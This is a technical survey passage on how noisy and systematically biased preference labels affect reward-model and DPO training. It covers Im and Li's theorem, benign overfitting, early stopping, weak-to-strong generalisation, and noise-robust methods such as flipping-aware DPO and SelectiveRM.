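None of these simulations meets the conditions of the theorem. With random flips, the centres were 120 degrees apart, so cos φ was 0.5, but it had to be below 0.2. With uncertain judges, the centres were exactly opposite each other, which breaks the upper limit on tan φ. The datasets were also at least ten million times too small. The results are good evidence that the error has the predicted shape, and that tighter clusters and more data help. They can't confirm the bound itself, because it doesn't apply to any of the cases tested.

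### Tests on Llama

The second set of experiments fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the embeddings could change during training. Im and Li used Anthropic's persona datasets, which consist of short statements that either fit or contradict a trait. They avoided the better-known Anthropic-HH dataset because researchers estimate that a quarter or more of its labels are already wrong, and those errors would have hidden the effect of low noise rates.

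The experiments compared two traits: a desire to remove safety precautions, and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. The average embeddings of the two groups of statements are close together for the first trait and further apart for the second. Training used 90 percent of each dataset and testing used the rest, with results averaged over ten runs at each noise rate. The main text gives the training length as one pass through the data, but the table of settings gives two.

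Accuracy on the better-separated trait stayed high up to a larger noise rate and then fell more steeply, while accuracy on the other trait began to fall sooner and almost linearly. Both patterns appeared with all three losses, and with uncertain judges as well as random flips. This agrees with the theory, but two datasets can't isolate the effect of separation, because the traits may differ in other ways that affect how easy they are to learn.

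In the tests with uncertain judges, the researchers needed a temperature of 6.5 to make 30 percent of labels wrong for the first trait, and 34.25 for the second. They took the true reward from a linear classifier they had trained on the model's own embeddings. Labels made this way have the form the theory assumes, so the tests favour the theory.

Im and Li also report that the distance between the two average embeddings ranges from 3.3 to 19.5 across three language models. These distances are small compared with the length of Llama's embeddings, which is about 140. If the other models' embeddings are of similar length, the angle between the two average embeddings is about 1 to 8 degrees, but the theorem requires at least 157 degrees.

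When the angle between the clusters is small, all the embeddings share a large common component, which is almost absent when the clusters are nearly opposite. This component cancels out of w only if the two labels are equally common. Random flips usually leave slightly more of one label than the other, and the surplus pushes the model towards the same answer on every prompt. With 1,000 comparisons, 30 percent flips and centres 8 degrees apart, this push would typically be more than ten times as strong as the signal that separates the clusters. Clean, balanced data would not produce this push, so the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² would greatly understate the effect of the flips.

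A model that only compared the two averages should therefore do badly on Llama's embeddings, but the fine-tuned Llama did well, probably because its training went beyond the early stage that the proof describes. Once the model favours "yes" too strongly, the comparisons labelled "no" have lower margins, so DPO gives them more weight, which corrects the imbalance. Changes to the embeddings may also help. The Llama results have the shape that the theorem predicts, but probably for partly different reasons.

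### Can developers use the result?

Im and Li suggest that developers examine the geometry of their data before training. If the embeddings form tight, well-separated clusters, ordinary training should tolerate noisy labels. Otherwise, a method designed for noise would be safer. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but the theorem can't be used to determine how much separation is enough, because its threshold has no practical meaning at realistic dataset sizes.

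The check also depends on the labels the developer is worried about. Flips shrink the distance between the averages of the two labelled groups by the same factor of 1 − 2ε. If the true averages are 10 units apart and 30 percent of labels are wrong, the developer will measure a distance of 4. Clean labels on clusters 4 units apart would give the same measurement. A small set of carefully checked labels would distinguish these cases and give a direct estimate of the noise rate. Ordinary preference data would raise a further difficulty, because long and varied responses don't divide the prompts into two groups.

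Im and Li name two main limits of their analysis. It covers training on a fixed set of comparisons but not online reinforcement learning, where new comparisons keep arriving. It also leaves out losses designed for noise, such as robust DPO, which they propose to study next.

The argument behind the theorem gives part of the answer for noise-corrected losses. At zero margin, robust DPO, conservative DPO and the noisy likelihood all give every comparison equal influence, as ordinary DPO does, so they begin with the same boundary and differ only in how fast they move. Switching to a noise-corrected loss can therefore barely reduce the pairwise error in the early stage that the theorem covers. Any benefit has to come later, once the margins have grown apart.

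## Why do large neural networks make the question harder?

The guarantees described so far assume fixed features or cover only the start of training. In a large language model, the features change during training, and the network has enough parameters to fit every label in its dataset, including the wrong ones. Its size and how it is trained both affect whether it does so and how much that harms its predictions on new comparisons.

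### Why counting parameters doesn't help

The classical way to bound a model's error on new data is to take its error on the training data and add a penalty for capacity, meaning the range of label patterns it could have fitted. One common measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. Give n training examples random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h in the family that agrees with them best, and average its agreement over many random labellings:

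E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

The complexity of a model family is near 0 if no model in it can fit random labels better than chance, and 1 if some model in it can fit any labels perfectly. At 1, the bound on error allows a model to be wrong on every new example. *LEASE* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for reward models, but it is informative only if the complexity is small.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. With the true labels, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 86 percent on new ones. With random labels, it still reached 100 percent on the training images but only 10 percent on new ones, which is chance. Any bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images must therefore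 allow for 90 points if it depends only on the network and the number of images, because both are the same in the two cases.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network limited to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. The idea that training only ever finds simple functions, making the network's real capacity small, therefore doesn't explain the results. Standard regularisation didn't explain them either. It improved accuracy by a few points, but most of the networks generalised reasonably well without it and could still fit random labels with it.

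Yet networks can also learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best network still classified 91 percent of new digits correctly. With only two possible labels, the same dilution would make about 49.5 percent of the labels wrong.

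The network needed far more data as the proportion of random labels grew. It took about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, or 23-fold. The inverse-square rule that holds for simpler models predicts a similar increase, by a factor of 21.5. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random labels push the weights in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of correct labels add up.

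*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found a similar result for reward learning. Bradley-Terry randomness changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, but performance still followed the same mathematical trend as with noiseless labels, with a looser fit. The paper's theorem for noisy labels predicts this trend only with more comparisons.

### Learning clean patterns before wrong labels

A network can tolerate wrong labels if it learns the general pattern first and training stops before it memorises the errors. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this happens when the data form tight clusters. If 20 of the 100 nearly identical examples in a cluster have the wrong label, the 80 correct labels outweigh them, because a change in the weights that affects one example affects the others almost equally.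 To fit the wrong labels as well, the network must use the small differences between those examples and their neighbours, which takes a much larger change in the weights.

The proof uses the network's Jacobian, the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. Its large singular values correspond to changes that whole clusters share, and its small ones to changes that separate examples within a cluster. Along a direction with singular value s, gradient descent shrinks the error roughly like exp(−ηs²t), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, so the error shrinks 100 times as fast along a direction with ten times the singular value. By the time training has removed 99 percent of the error along the faster direction, it has removed less than 5 percent along the slower one.

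If the two labels are −1 and +1, the theorem tolerates wrong labels on up to a quarter of each cluster, even if an adversary chooses which ones. After a few steps, the network classifies every point near a cluster centre correctly. Like Im and Li's few-step analysis, this result guarantees success below a threshold but doesn't predict how the error grows with ε. It also assumes a single hidden layer, fixed output weights, a squared loss, and examples that all lie very close to their cluster centres.

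More recent experiments have found the same order of learning in language models. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on reasoning problems with some wrong answers first learned the correct rule and, at that stage, answered even the mislabelled training problems correctly. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved nearly all new problems. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models learned an arithmetic rule internally even when about 80 percent of the labels were wrong, but fitting the wrong labels kept the rule from showing in their answers. The researchers could not fully separate the neurons that encoded the rule from those that stored the exceptions. These tasks have exact rules, which preferences usually don't.

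Reward models memorise as well. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares how often models predict a pair's recorded label when the pair is in their training data and when it isn't. The difference is the pair's memorisation score, so rates of 95 and 60 percent would give a score of 35 points. For the vast majority of pairs, models predicted the recorded label more often when they had trained on the pair, and the scores were strongly correlated across model sizes.

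Researchers at the AI company Cohere report in *Command A* (2025) that a second pass through the data made the performance of their reward models collapse. They therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then used about 350,000 better ones in a separate stage.

A single pass might be safer because, if the comparisons are independent, each update uses a new pair and so on average improves predictions for new noisy labels. This pushes the model towards the noisy preference probability P′, which still favours the right response if ε is below 50 percent. On a second pass, the model can lower its loss just by memorising individual labels.

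### How much harm does a perfect fit do?

Memorising a wrong label doesn't have to affect predictions for other examples. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it does for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and they studied the smallest set. The label noise then adds an error of about the noise variance times

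k/n + n/R,

where k is the number of high-variance directions in the features, and R is the effective number of low-variance ones. With 1,000 examples, five important features and 10,000 equally small ones, noise adds about 10 percent of its own variance to the error (taking the theorem's constant as 1). With a million small features it adds only 0.6 percent.

The model can store each training example's label error in that example's own combination of the small features. A new example shares almost none of that combination, so the stored error barely changes its prediction.

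This harmless, or benign, overfitting depends on restrictive conditions. The total variance of the small features must be small compared with n. If the list of features is infinite and stays the same as data accumulate, the variance of the kth feature must shrink almost exactly in proportion to 1/k, and even k^(−1.1) is too fast. The average label must also be a linear function of the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that overfitting is generally not benign when it isn't.

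Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that fitting noisy labels exactly usually does limited but lasting harm to a real network's accuracy. They call this tempered overfitting, in which the error settles, with more data, above the best possible value but below that of random guessing. In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier ends up no better than chance.

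Nearest-neighbour classifiers illustrate the difference. They label a new example by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The table gives the error against the true label, assuming that all these neighbours have the same true label and that label flips are random.

| Noise rate ε | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 101 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
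| 20% | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 16% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only one neighbour copies a single noisy label, and more data doesn't help. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the dataset, the error from noisy labels eventually disappears at any noise rate below 50 percent.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles until it fitted every label. Its error rose with the flip rate and stayed above zero as they added data. When they stopped training early, the networks behaved more like nearest-neighbour classifiers that use many neighbours. They also trained a basic neural network, a multilayer perceptron, on a simpler digit task. After a single pass through the data, its error approached the best possible value despite the noise, but when they trained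 it to a perfect fit, the noise did lasting harm to its accuracy.

Bartlett's result doesn't contradict this, because it applies in a different limit. Benign overfitting is most common when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add examples. It isn't clear which limit better describes a model with billions of parameters trained on 161,000 comparisons.

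Theorists have since proved versions of tempered overfitting for some networks. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) covers networks with binary weights that classify a noisy training set perfectly. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies regression where an adversary corrupts a share ε of the labels, and the remaining error in its bound is proportional to ε. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is more optimistic, concluding that for two classes a network can achieve the lowest possible error at any random noise rate below 50 percent. But the proof assumes that the network's predictions converge to the correct probabilities for the noisy labels as data accumulate, and a network that keeps fitting individual flipped labels doesn't meet that assumption.

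The late collapse in Gao and colleagues' preference experiments looks more like the last column of the table than the first, so their policies may have averaged over many labels instead of fitting each one. But a small β alone can produce a similar curve.

### Logistic losses on pairs

Most of the theory of benign overfitting concerns squared losses, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still described classification as far less well understood, even with linear models. This gap matters for reward models because training one is, as Zhao points out, logistic regression on reward differences. Theorems about logistic regression therefore apply to preferences as long as the features stay fixed.

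The most relevant recent result is in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes Gaussian features, labels drawn from a true logistic model, and at least as many feature directions as examples. Some weights then fit every label exactly, including the unlikely ones. If training never stops, the weights keep growing, and the expected logistic loss on new data grows without limit.

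The pairwise error can stay the same while this happens. If all the weights grow tenfold, a new pair's margin of −0.5 becomes −5. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but its loss rises from 0.97 to 5.01. In DPO, larger margins also mean that the policy has moved further from the reference policy, so the model's behaviour can change a lot while the pairwise error stays the same.

Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids this problem if it stops at the right time. As the dataset grows, the resulting model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and its classification error approaches the lowest possible. They also show that, for a broad class of problems, any method that fits all the labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

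It is hard to know when to stop training. In the simplest version of the theorem, training stops when the loss falls to the level that the true weights would achieve. If judges prefer the better response 90 percent of the time on every pair, that level is about 0.33, and randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels raises it to about 0.57. A developer doesn't know the true weights, so Wu and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time rather than a practical algorithm. In practice, a developer would probably watch the loss on comparisons held back from training.

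The type of noise also matters. Bradley-Terry randomness fits the theorem's assumptions however uncertain the judges are, but random label flips violate them because no logistic model produces the resulting probabilities. Wu and colleagues' basic bound on the logistic loss still holds under this misspecification, but it no longer implies anything about calibration or classification error. The theorem closest to ordinary reward-model training therefore gives little information about pairwise error under the simplest kind of label noise.

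### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features, and researchers disagree about how much it changes them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regularised fine-tuning keeps the weights close enough to their starting values for the network to behave like a linear model. Its features are the gradients of the network's output at the pretrained weights. If that is right, theorists could adapt guarantees for models with fixed features, though the linear model would have as many features as the network has trainable weights.

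The simplest case is a reward model in which only the new final layer is trained. Its capacity depends on the size of the embedding, typically a few thousand numbers, instead of on billions of weights. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) derives a generalisation bound for ensembles of reward models with this design in mind.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose features do change. It identifies four regimes, which depend on how large the initial weights are in different layers. When the earlier layers start with smaller weights, the network can both reuse its pretrained features and refine them.

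This difference could help or hurt when labels are noisy. Changing features might bring similar comparisons closer together, so that correct labels outweigh wrong ones, or they might make it easier for the network to single out a wrong label and memorise it. Neither theory seems to establish which happens in preference training. Some evidence suggests that restricting the changes helps. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which methods that train only a small set of parameters were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20 to 60 percent.

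Long responses also make memorisation easier, because a response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With β = 0.1, DPO reaches a margin of 2 when the log-probability ratio between the responses shifts by 20. If each response has 200 tokens, the policy can do this by changing each token's probability by about 5 percent. Fitting a wrong label on a long pair may therefore take only small changes, unlike fitting one inside one of Li and colleagues' tight clusters. Those changes also affect other responses that use the same words, and current theorems don't cover how far the effect spreads.

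### How many independent comparisons are there?

Most proofs assume that every comparison is an independent draw. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes in its error bound that each triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response is drawn independently. But developers often collect several responses to one prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If a rater misreads the best response and puts it last, that one mistake makes three labels wrong.

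A dataset with 10,000 prompts and six pairs per prompt has 60,000 comparisons, but it contains less information than 60,000 independent ones. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent comparisons by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and c is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the 60,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 24,000 independent ones. With perfect correlation, they would contain only as much as 10,000.

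Comparisons that share responses can also help reveal errors. If the true order is A, B, C and the label for A against C is flipped, the three labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking fits all three labels. If the label for A against B is flipped instead, the labels fit the order B, A, C, so they don't reveal the error.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) handles repeated prompts by treating prompts as the independent units and using a separate term for the random sampling of responses to each prompt. This method might carry over to preferences. The paper's rewards come from a fixed, automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct, so a version for preferences would need a further term for judges' errors, including those that affect several pairs at once.

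### Strong students with weak teachers

Weak-to-strong generalisation is a useful test of these explanations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if the teacher scores 70 percent and the student would score 90 percent with correct labels, a student that scores 80 percent with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

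The teacher's mistakes are label noise for the student. If they were random flips, the student could average them out, and it would be no surprise that it did better than the teacher. But a trained teacher's mistakes depend on the input, and a strong enough student could learn to copy them.

Most theories of how a student can outperform its teacher give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves for linear regression that stopping the student's training early can filter out noise in the teacher's less important directions. The mechanism resembles early learning on noisy labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* shows that a student can outperform its teacher without these advantages. Its student has the same capacity and training rule as the teacher and trains to convergence, but it trains on a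 limited number of newly labelled examples, which don't contain enough information to reproduce the teacher exactly.

How much the student can gain depends on the problem. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that a student's error can be proportional to the square of its teacher's. Ignoring the constant, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. An earlier lower bound rules out a better rate, and reaching this one requires a particular kind of target function and stopping training at the right time. Under other conditions the gain is smaller or disappears.

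A student must also predict differently from its teacher to outperform it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gap between the student's and teacher's errors depends on how much their predictions differ. For classification, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher must already be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train for too long.

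These models mostly have fixed features, but Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network, the student, that learns its own features while training on a teacher's labels. When data are scarce, the student may fit all the labels and still generalise well, or it may fail, depending on the amount of data. When data are plentiful, it corrects many of the wrong labels early in training, but further training can make its predictions worse.

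Something similar can work for preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes experiments in which Tao and Li (2025) trained a weak language model to label comparisons and used its labels to train a stronger policy by DPO. The stronger policy sometimes matched or beat one trained on human labels. Human labels are noisy too, and a model's labels may be more consistent, so these results don't necessarily mean that the weak model made fewer errors.

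Consistency helps only if the teacher is right. If a weak teacher always prefers the longer answer, its student can learn that rule as early and as easily as any correct one, and stopping training early won't remove it. Test comparisons with the same bias would not expose the problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore tests weak-to-strong reward models on preferences that differ from those in their training data.

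## What changes when labelling errors follow a pattern?

A hurried annotator may pick the longer response without reading either closely. These mistakes all favour longer responses, and a preference model can learn that bias. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore produce very different models, depending on which mistakes the annotators made.

### The same noise rate with different results

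In this hypothetical calculation, two responses differ only in quality and length. The differences are independent standard normal variables, and the true label always favours the better response. With probability 0.2, the annotator ignores quality and picks the longer response. The longer response is worse half of the time, so 10 percent of the labels are wrong.

Consider a learner that compares averages, as models do in the early training that Im and Li analysed. It multiplies each pair's quality and length differences by the recorded label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. Labels that follow quality build up the quality weight, and labels that follow length build up the length weight. With unlimited data the weights on quality and length are

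w = √(2/π) · (0.8, 0.2).

The correct model puts all its weight on quality. The learned direction is off by arctan(0.2/0.8), or 14 degrees, so the model misranks 14/180 of new pairs, or 7.8 percent. More comparisons only bring the estimate closer to this wrong direction. If 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random instead, the length differences cancel out and the error goes to zero as comparisons are added.

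Other losses don't remove the problem. With these normally distributed differences, a linear reward model that minimises the logistic loss or IPO's squared loss ends up pointing in the same direction. Robust DPO's corrected loss does too, even if the developer supplies the exact noise rate of 10 percent, because the correction applies the same error rate to every label.

A more flexible model could learn a separate preference for each kind of pair. When the better response is longer, the labels are always right. When it is shorter, 20 percent of the labels are wrong, but the majority is still right, so a flexible model with unlimited data makes no errors. If annotators pick by length more than half of the time, the majority label is wrong on every pair whose better response is shorter, which is half of all pairs. The table gives the pairwise error with unlimited data.

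| Noise rate ε | Random flips, either model | Length-driven errors, linear model | Length-driven errors, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 31.3% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 42.2% | 50% |

The flexible model fails at a noise rate of 25 percent. This is half the limit for random flips and within the 20 to 40 percent range that Gao and colleagues give for real data.

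### When an average noise rate is enough

Im and Li remark that if the chance of a flip varies between comparisons, their theorem still applies with ε set to the average, because the proof only requires controlling the number of wrong labels. The length example contradicts this as a general rule. Its flip rates of zero and 20 percent average 10 percent, so it has as many wrong labels as 10 percent random flips, but the result differs because the length-driven errors all bias the model in the same direction.

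To see when the remark holds, let v be the feature difference between the two responses, s the true label and ε(v) the flip rate. With unlimited data, the averaging learner finds

E[(1 − 2ε(v)) · s · v].

If the flip rate is unrelated to v, the factor comes out of the average as 1 − 2ε, where ε is the mean rate, and the remark is correct. This would happen if a developer assigned pairs at random to two raters, one who errs 2 percent of the time and one who errs 18 percent. Im and Li rely on the same condition in their proof when they bound how far the embeddings scatter sideways. They ignore the flips at that step "due to the symmetry in the uniform distribution", which is valid only if flips are equally likely on either side.

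The direction can stay the same under a weaker condition. In the example, the flip rate may depend on the size of the quality or length difference, provided that it doesn't depend on which response is longer. The length differences then still cancel out, but the signal's strength can no longer be calculated from the average flip rate alone. If Gaussian errors in the judges' quality scores make 10 percent of labels wrong, 95 percent of the signal remains, compared with 80 percent under random flips. More remains because the Gaussian errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, which contribute little to the average.

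This explains how Gao and colleagues could find that the kind of noise hardly mattered. Their three kinds of noise depend only on the gap between the gold scores, so none favours a response for a feature irrelevant to quality. In this calculation, all three therefore leave the direction unchanged and differ only in how much data the learner needs.

The experiment also couldn't detect a length bias in the gold reward model. If that model overrated long responses, the experiment counted length as quality.

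### How patterned are real errors?

The clearest measurements concern AI judges and trained reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five features common in machine-written text: length, structure such as lists, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. It compares the choices of reward models and AI judges with those of people, using pairs of responses generated to isolate each feature.

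The models preferred the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 percent of the time. These figures alone don't show errors, since people may like lists and detail too. But for vagueness and jargon, the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs. If a developer used such a model to label similar pairs, most of the labels would be wrong, judged by those people's preferences.

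The evidence about human annotators is less direct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* connects the models' biases to differences between the preferred and rejected responses in their training data. Annotators might have caused those differences by using length or formatting as a shortcut, but they might also have liked the longer responses for good reasons.

Asking several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 20 percent of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4 percent, compared with 20 percent if they share all their errors. In the TaP data described earlier, language models agreed with each other more than with people, which suggests that real judges share some of their errors.

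These studies often mention fatigue as a source of error, but they offer less evidence for it than that implies. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that longer responses put more load on annotators and may raise the error rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also list tiredness, inattention and subjective bias as sources of noise. Both papers use fatigue to motivate a method, but neither measures it. Fatigue may also do less damage than a bias towards length. If a tired rater makes more mistakes on long pairs, but in both directions, the flip rate depends on the amount of text and not on which response is longer.

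Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, to estimate how much noise varies between datasets. Cleanlab flagged 3.6 percent of the ratings in HelpSteer and 47.8 percent in SHP, although people labelled both. The figures were 39.0 percent for HH-RLHF, 6.1 percent for UltraFeedback and 1.4 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF.

A low figure from Cleanlab is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Cleanlab compares the labels with a trained model's predictions, and a model that has learned the annotators' bias will predict their biased labels. In the length example with 30 percent noise, a flexible model would predict the longer response even on pairs whose better response is shorter, so Cleanlab would tend to flag the correct labels on those pairs.

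### Estimating a flip rate for every comparison

If flip rates vary, a developer could try to estimate each one, as Xu and colleagues do in flipping-aware DPO (AAAI 2026). Their loss is the noisy likelihood from the discussion of corrected losses, but with a separate flip rate ε(x) for each comparison instead of a single ε.

In flipping-aware DPO, the estimated flip rate controls how strongly a label affects training. On a pair where the policy is undecided, ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.50. The flipping-aware version gives it 0.40 if the estimated flip rate is 10 percent and zero if the rate is 50 percent. At 80 percent the weight is −0.30, so the method trains towards the opposite label.

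A logistic regression estimates the flip rates from six features: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

According to the method's consistency theorem, minimising the corrected loss on flipped labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones, if data is unlimited and the true flip rate of every comparison is known. Strictly, the model must also be able to represent the clean preferences exactly, because otherwise the two losses penalise the remaining misfit differently.

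A second theorem shows that gradient descent quickly finds the right flip rates if the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each theorem therefore assumes the other's conclusion. Neither shows that alternating training will reach the right answer when both the policy and the flip rates start out wrong.

The starting point matters in practice. In one test by Xu and colleagues with 20 percent of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs was 97 to 99 percent when training included a warm-up stage for the flip model and 77 to 85 percent when it did not.

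The six features also can't represent the length example, because they don't change when the two responses swap places. They include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. Given these features, every pair has a 10 percent flip rate, although the real rates are zero and 20 percent. The policy might still rank the pairs correctly, but the consistency theorem wouldn't guarantee it. Adding the product of the signed length difference and the signed reward margin might help, because its sign shows whether the policy scores the longer or the shorter response higher.

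Xu and colleagues created a random flip model and reversed every pair whose computed flip probability was above 0.8. The table gives the pairwise error of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on clean test pairs from the HH Golden dialogue dataset.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
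| 30% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 41.4% | 43.2% | 1.2% |

DPO's error rises almost in step with the noise rate, with no long flat stretch before the collapse. This is expected because every label above the threshold is wrong, so a flexible model can learn the wrong preference for all of those pairs, and its error then equals the share of flipped labels. Robust DPO, which assumes a single flip rate, has no advantage by the time the noise rate reaches 30 percent.

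Flipping-aware DPO achieved its near-perfect results in a favourable test. The simulated flips were generated by a logistic model, and the estimator was also logistic. The flips closely followed the average length of the responses, which the estimator received as an input. Its estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, but real annotators' errors are unlikely to be so predictable.

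On UltraFeedback, a harder dataset, the method's accuracy with 40 percent of the labels flipped was 71 percent, against 52 percent for DPO. Without added flips, it was 73 percent against 68 percent, possibly because the method corrected natural errors in the labels. The two methods' win rates were almost equal in this case, so the higher accuracy didn't make the responses measurably better.

### Dropping labels that contradict similar examples

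Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. It assumes that a wrong rating will usually contradict the ratings of similar responses, and it does not estimate individual flip rates.

The method uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One collection contains each response with its recorded rating, and the other contains each response with the model's predicted rating. The mismatch between two items is the squared distance between the responses' embeddings plus the loss between their ratings. Suppose annotators rated nine of ten nearly identical answers as good and one as bad. Once the model predicts "good" for all ten, the answer rated bad has a large mismatch, because it has to be matched either with a similar response that has a different predicted rating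 or with a very different response.

Ordinary optimal transport must match all the data, so the model still has to fit unusual ratings. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the part that matches worst. In its experiments the best κ was close to 1 minus the noise rate, so a developer needs a rough idea of what share of the ratings is wrong to choose κ.

The first theorem bounds the average loss against the true ratings by the transport cost plus the average noise rate times the largest possible loss. With 10 percent noise and a maximum loss of 1, the second term is 0.1, and more data doesn't reduce it. Averaging the flip rates is valid here because the bound counts every wrong label at the maximum loss. The bound limits the damage from patterned errors, but it can't show that the damage disappears, as Im and Li's remark would require. The proof also assumes that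 the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, but the paper's two example losses, squared error and cross-entropy, don't.

When SelectiveRM leaves records out, a second theorem gives a similar bound for the records it keeps. Pan and colleagues argue that these records contain much less noise, but their argument assumes that wrong ratings stand out. If most annotators overrate long, padded answers, the inflated ratings are consistent with each other and easy to match. A careful annotator's low rating then looks like the mistake, and the method drops it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in adversarial settings where the noise imitates a systematic pattern in clean data, but an ordinary bias towards length could have the same effect.

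The SelectiveRM experiments added label flips to three datasets in which Cleanlab had found few errors, and trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best of 15 other noise-handling methods. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the new reward model's scores, its safety score on HarmBench rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.745.

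### A loss that tolerates uneven noise

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) study preferences between sequences of actions in control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. They distinguish uniform noise, where every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped, from what they call simple non-uniform noise, where that probability varies from pair to pair. Their theorem covers both kinds, but only for a particular loss function.

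The loss is 1 − tanh(αz), where z is the reward margin and α sets how sharply the loss changes around zero. It is symmetric: the losses for a label and for its reverse always add up to 2. If the clean label gives a loss of L, the reversed label gives 2 − L, and the expected loss on noisy labels is

(1 − ε(x))L + ε(x)(2 − L) = (1 − 2ε(x))L + 2ε(x).

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so as long as every flip rate is below 50 percent, the noise affects the comparison between models only by multiplying each pair's clean loss by a positive number. If a model has zero clean loss on every pair, it therefore remains the best model on noisy labels, however the flip rates vary. The logistic loss lacks this property because its values for the two possible labels don't add up to a constant.

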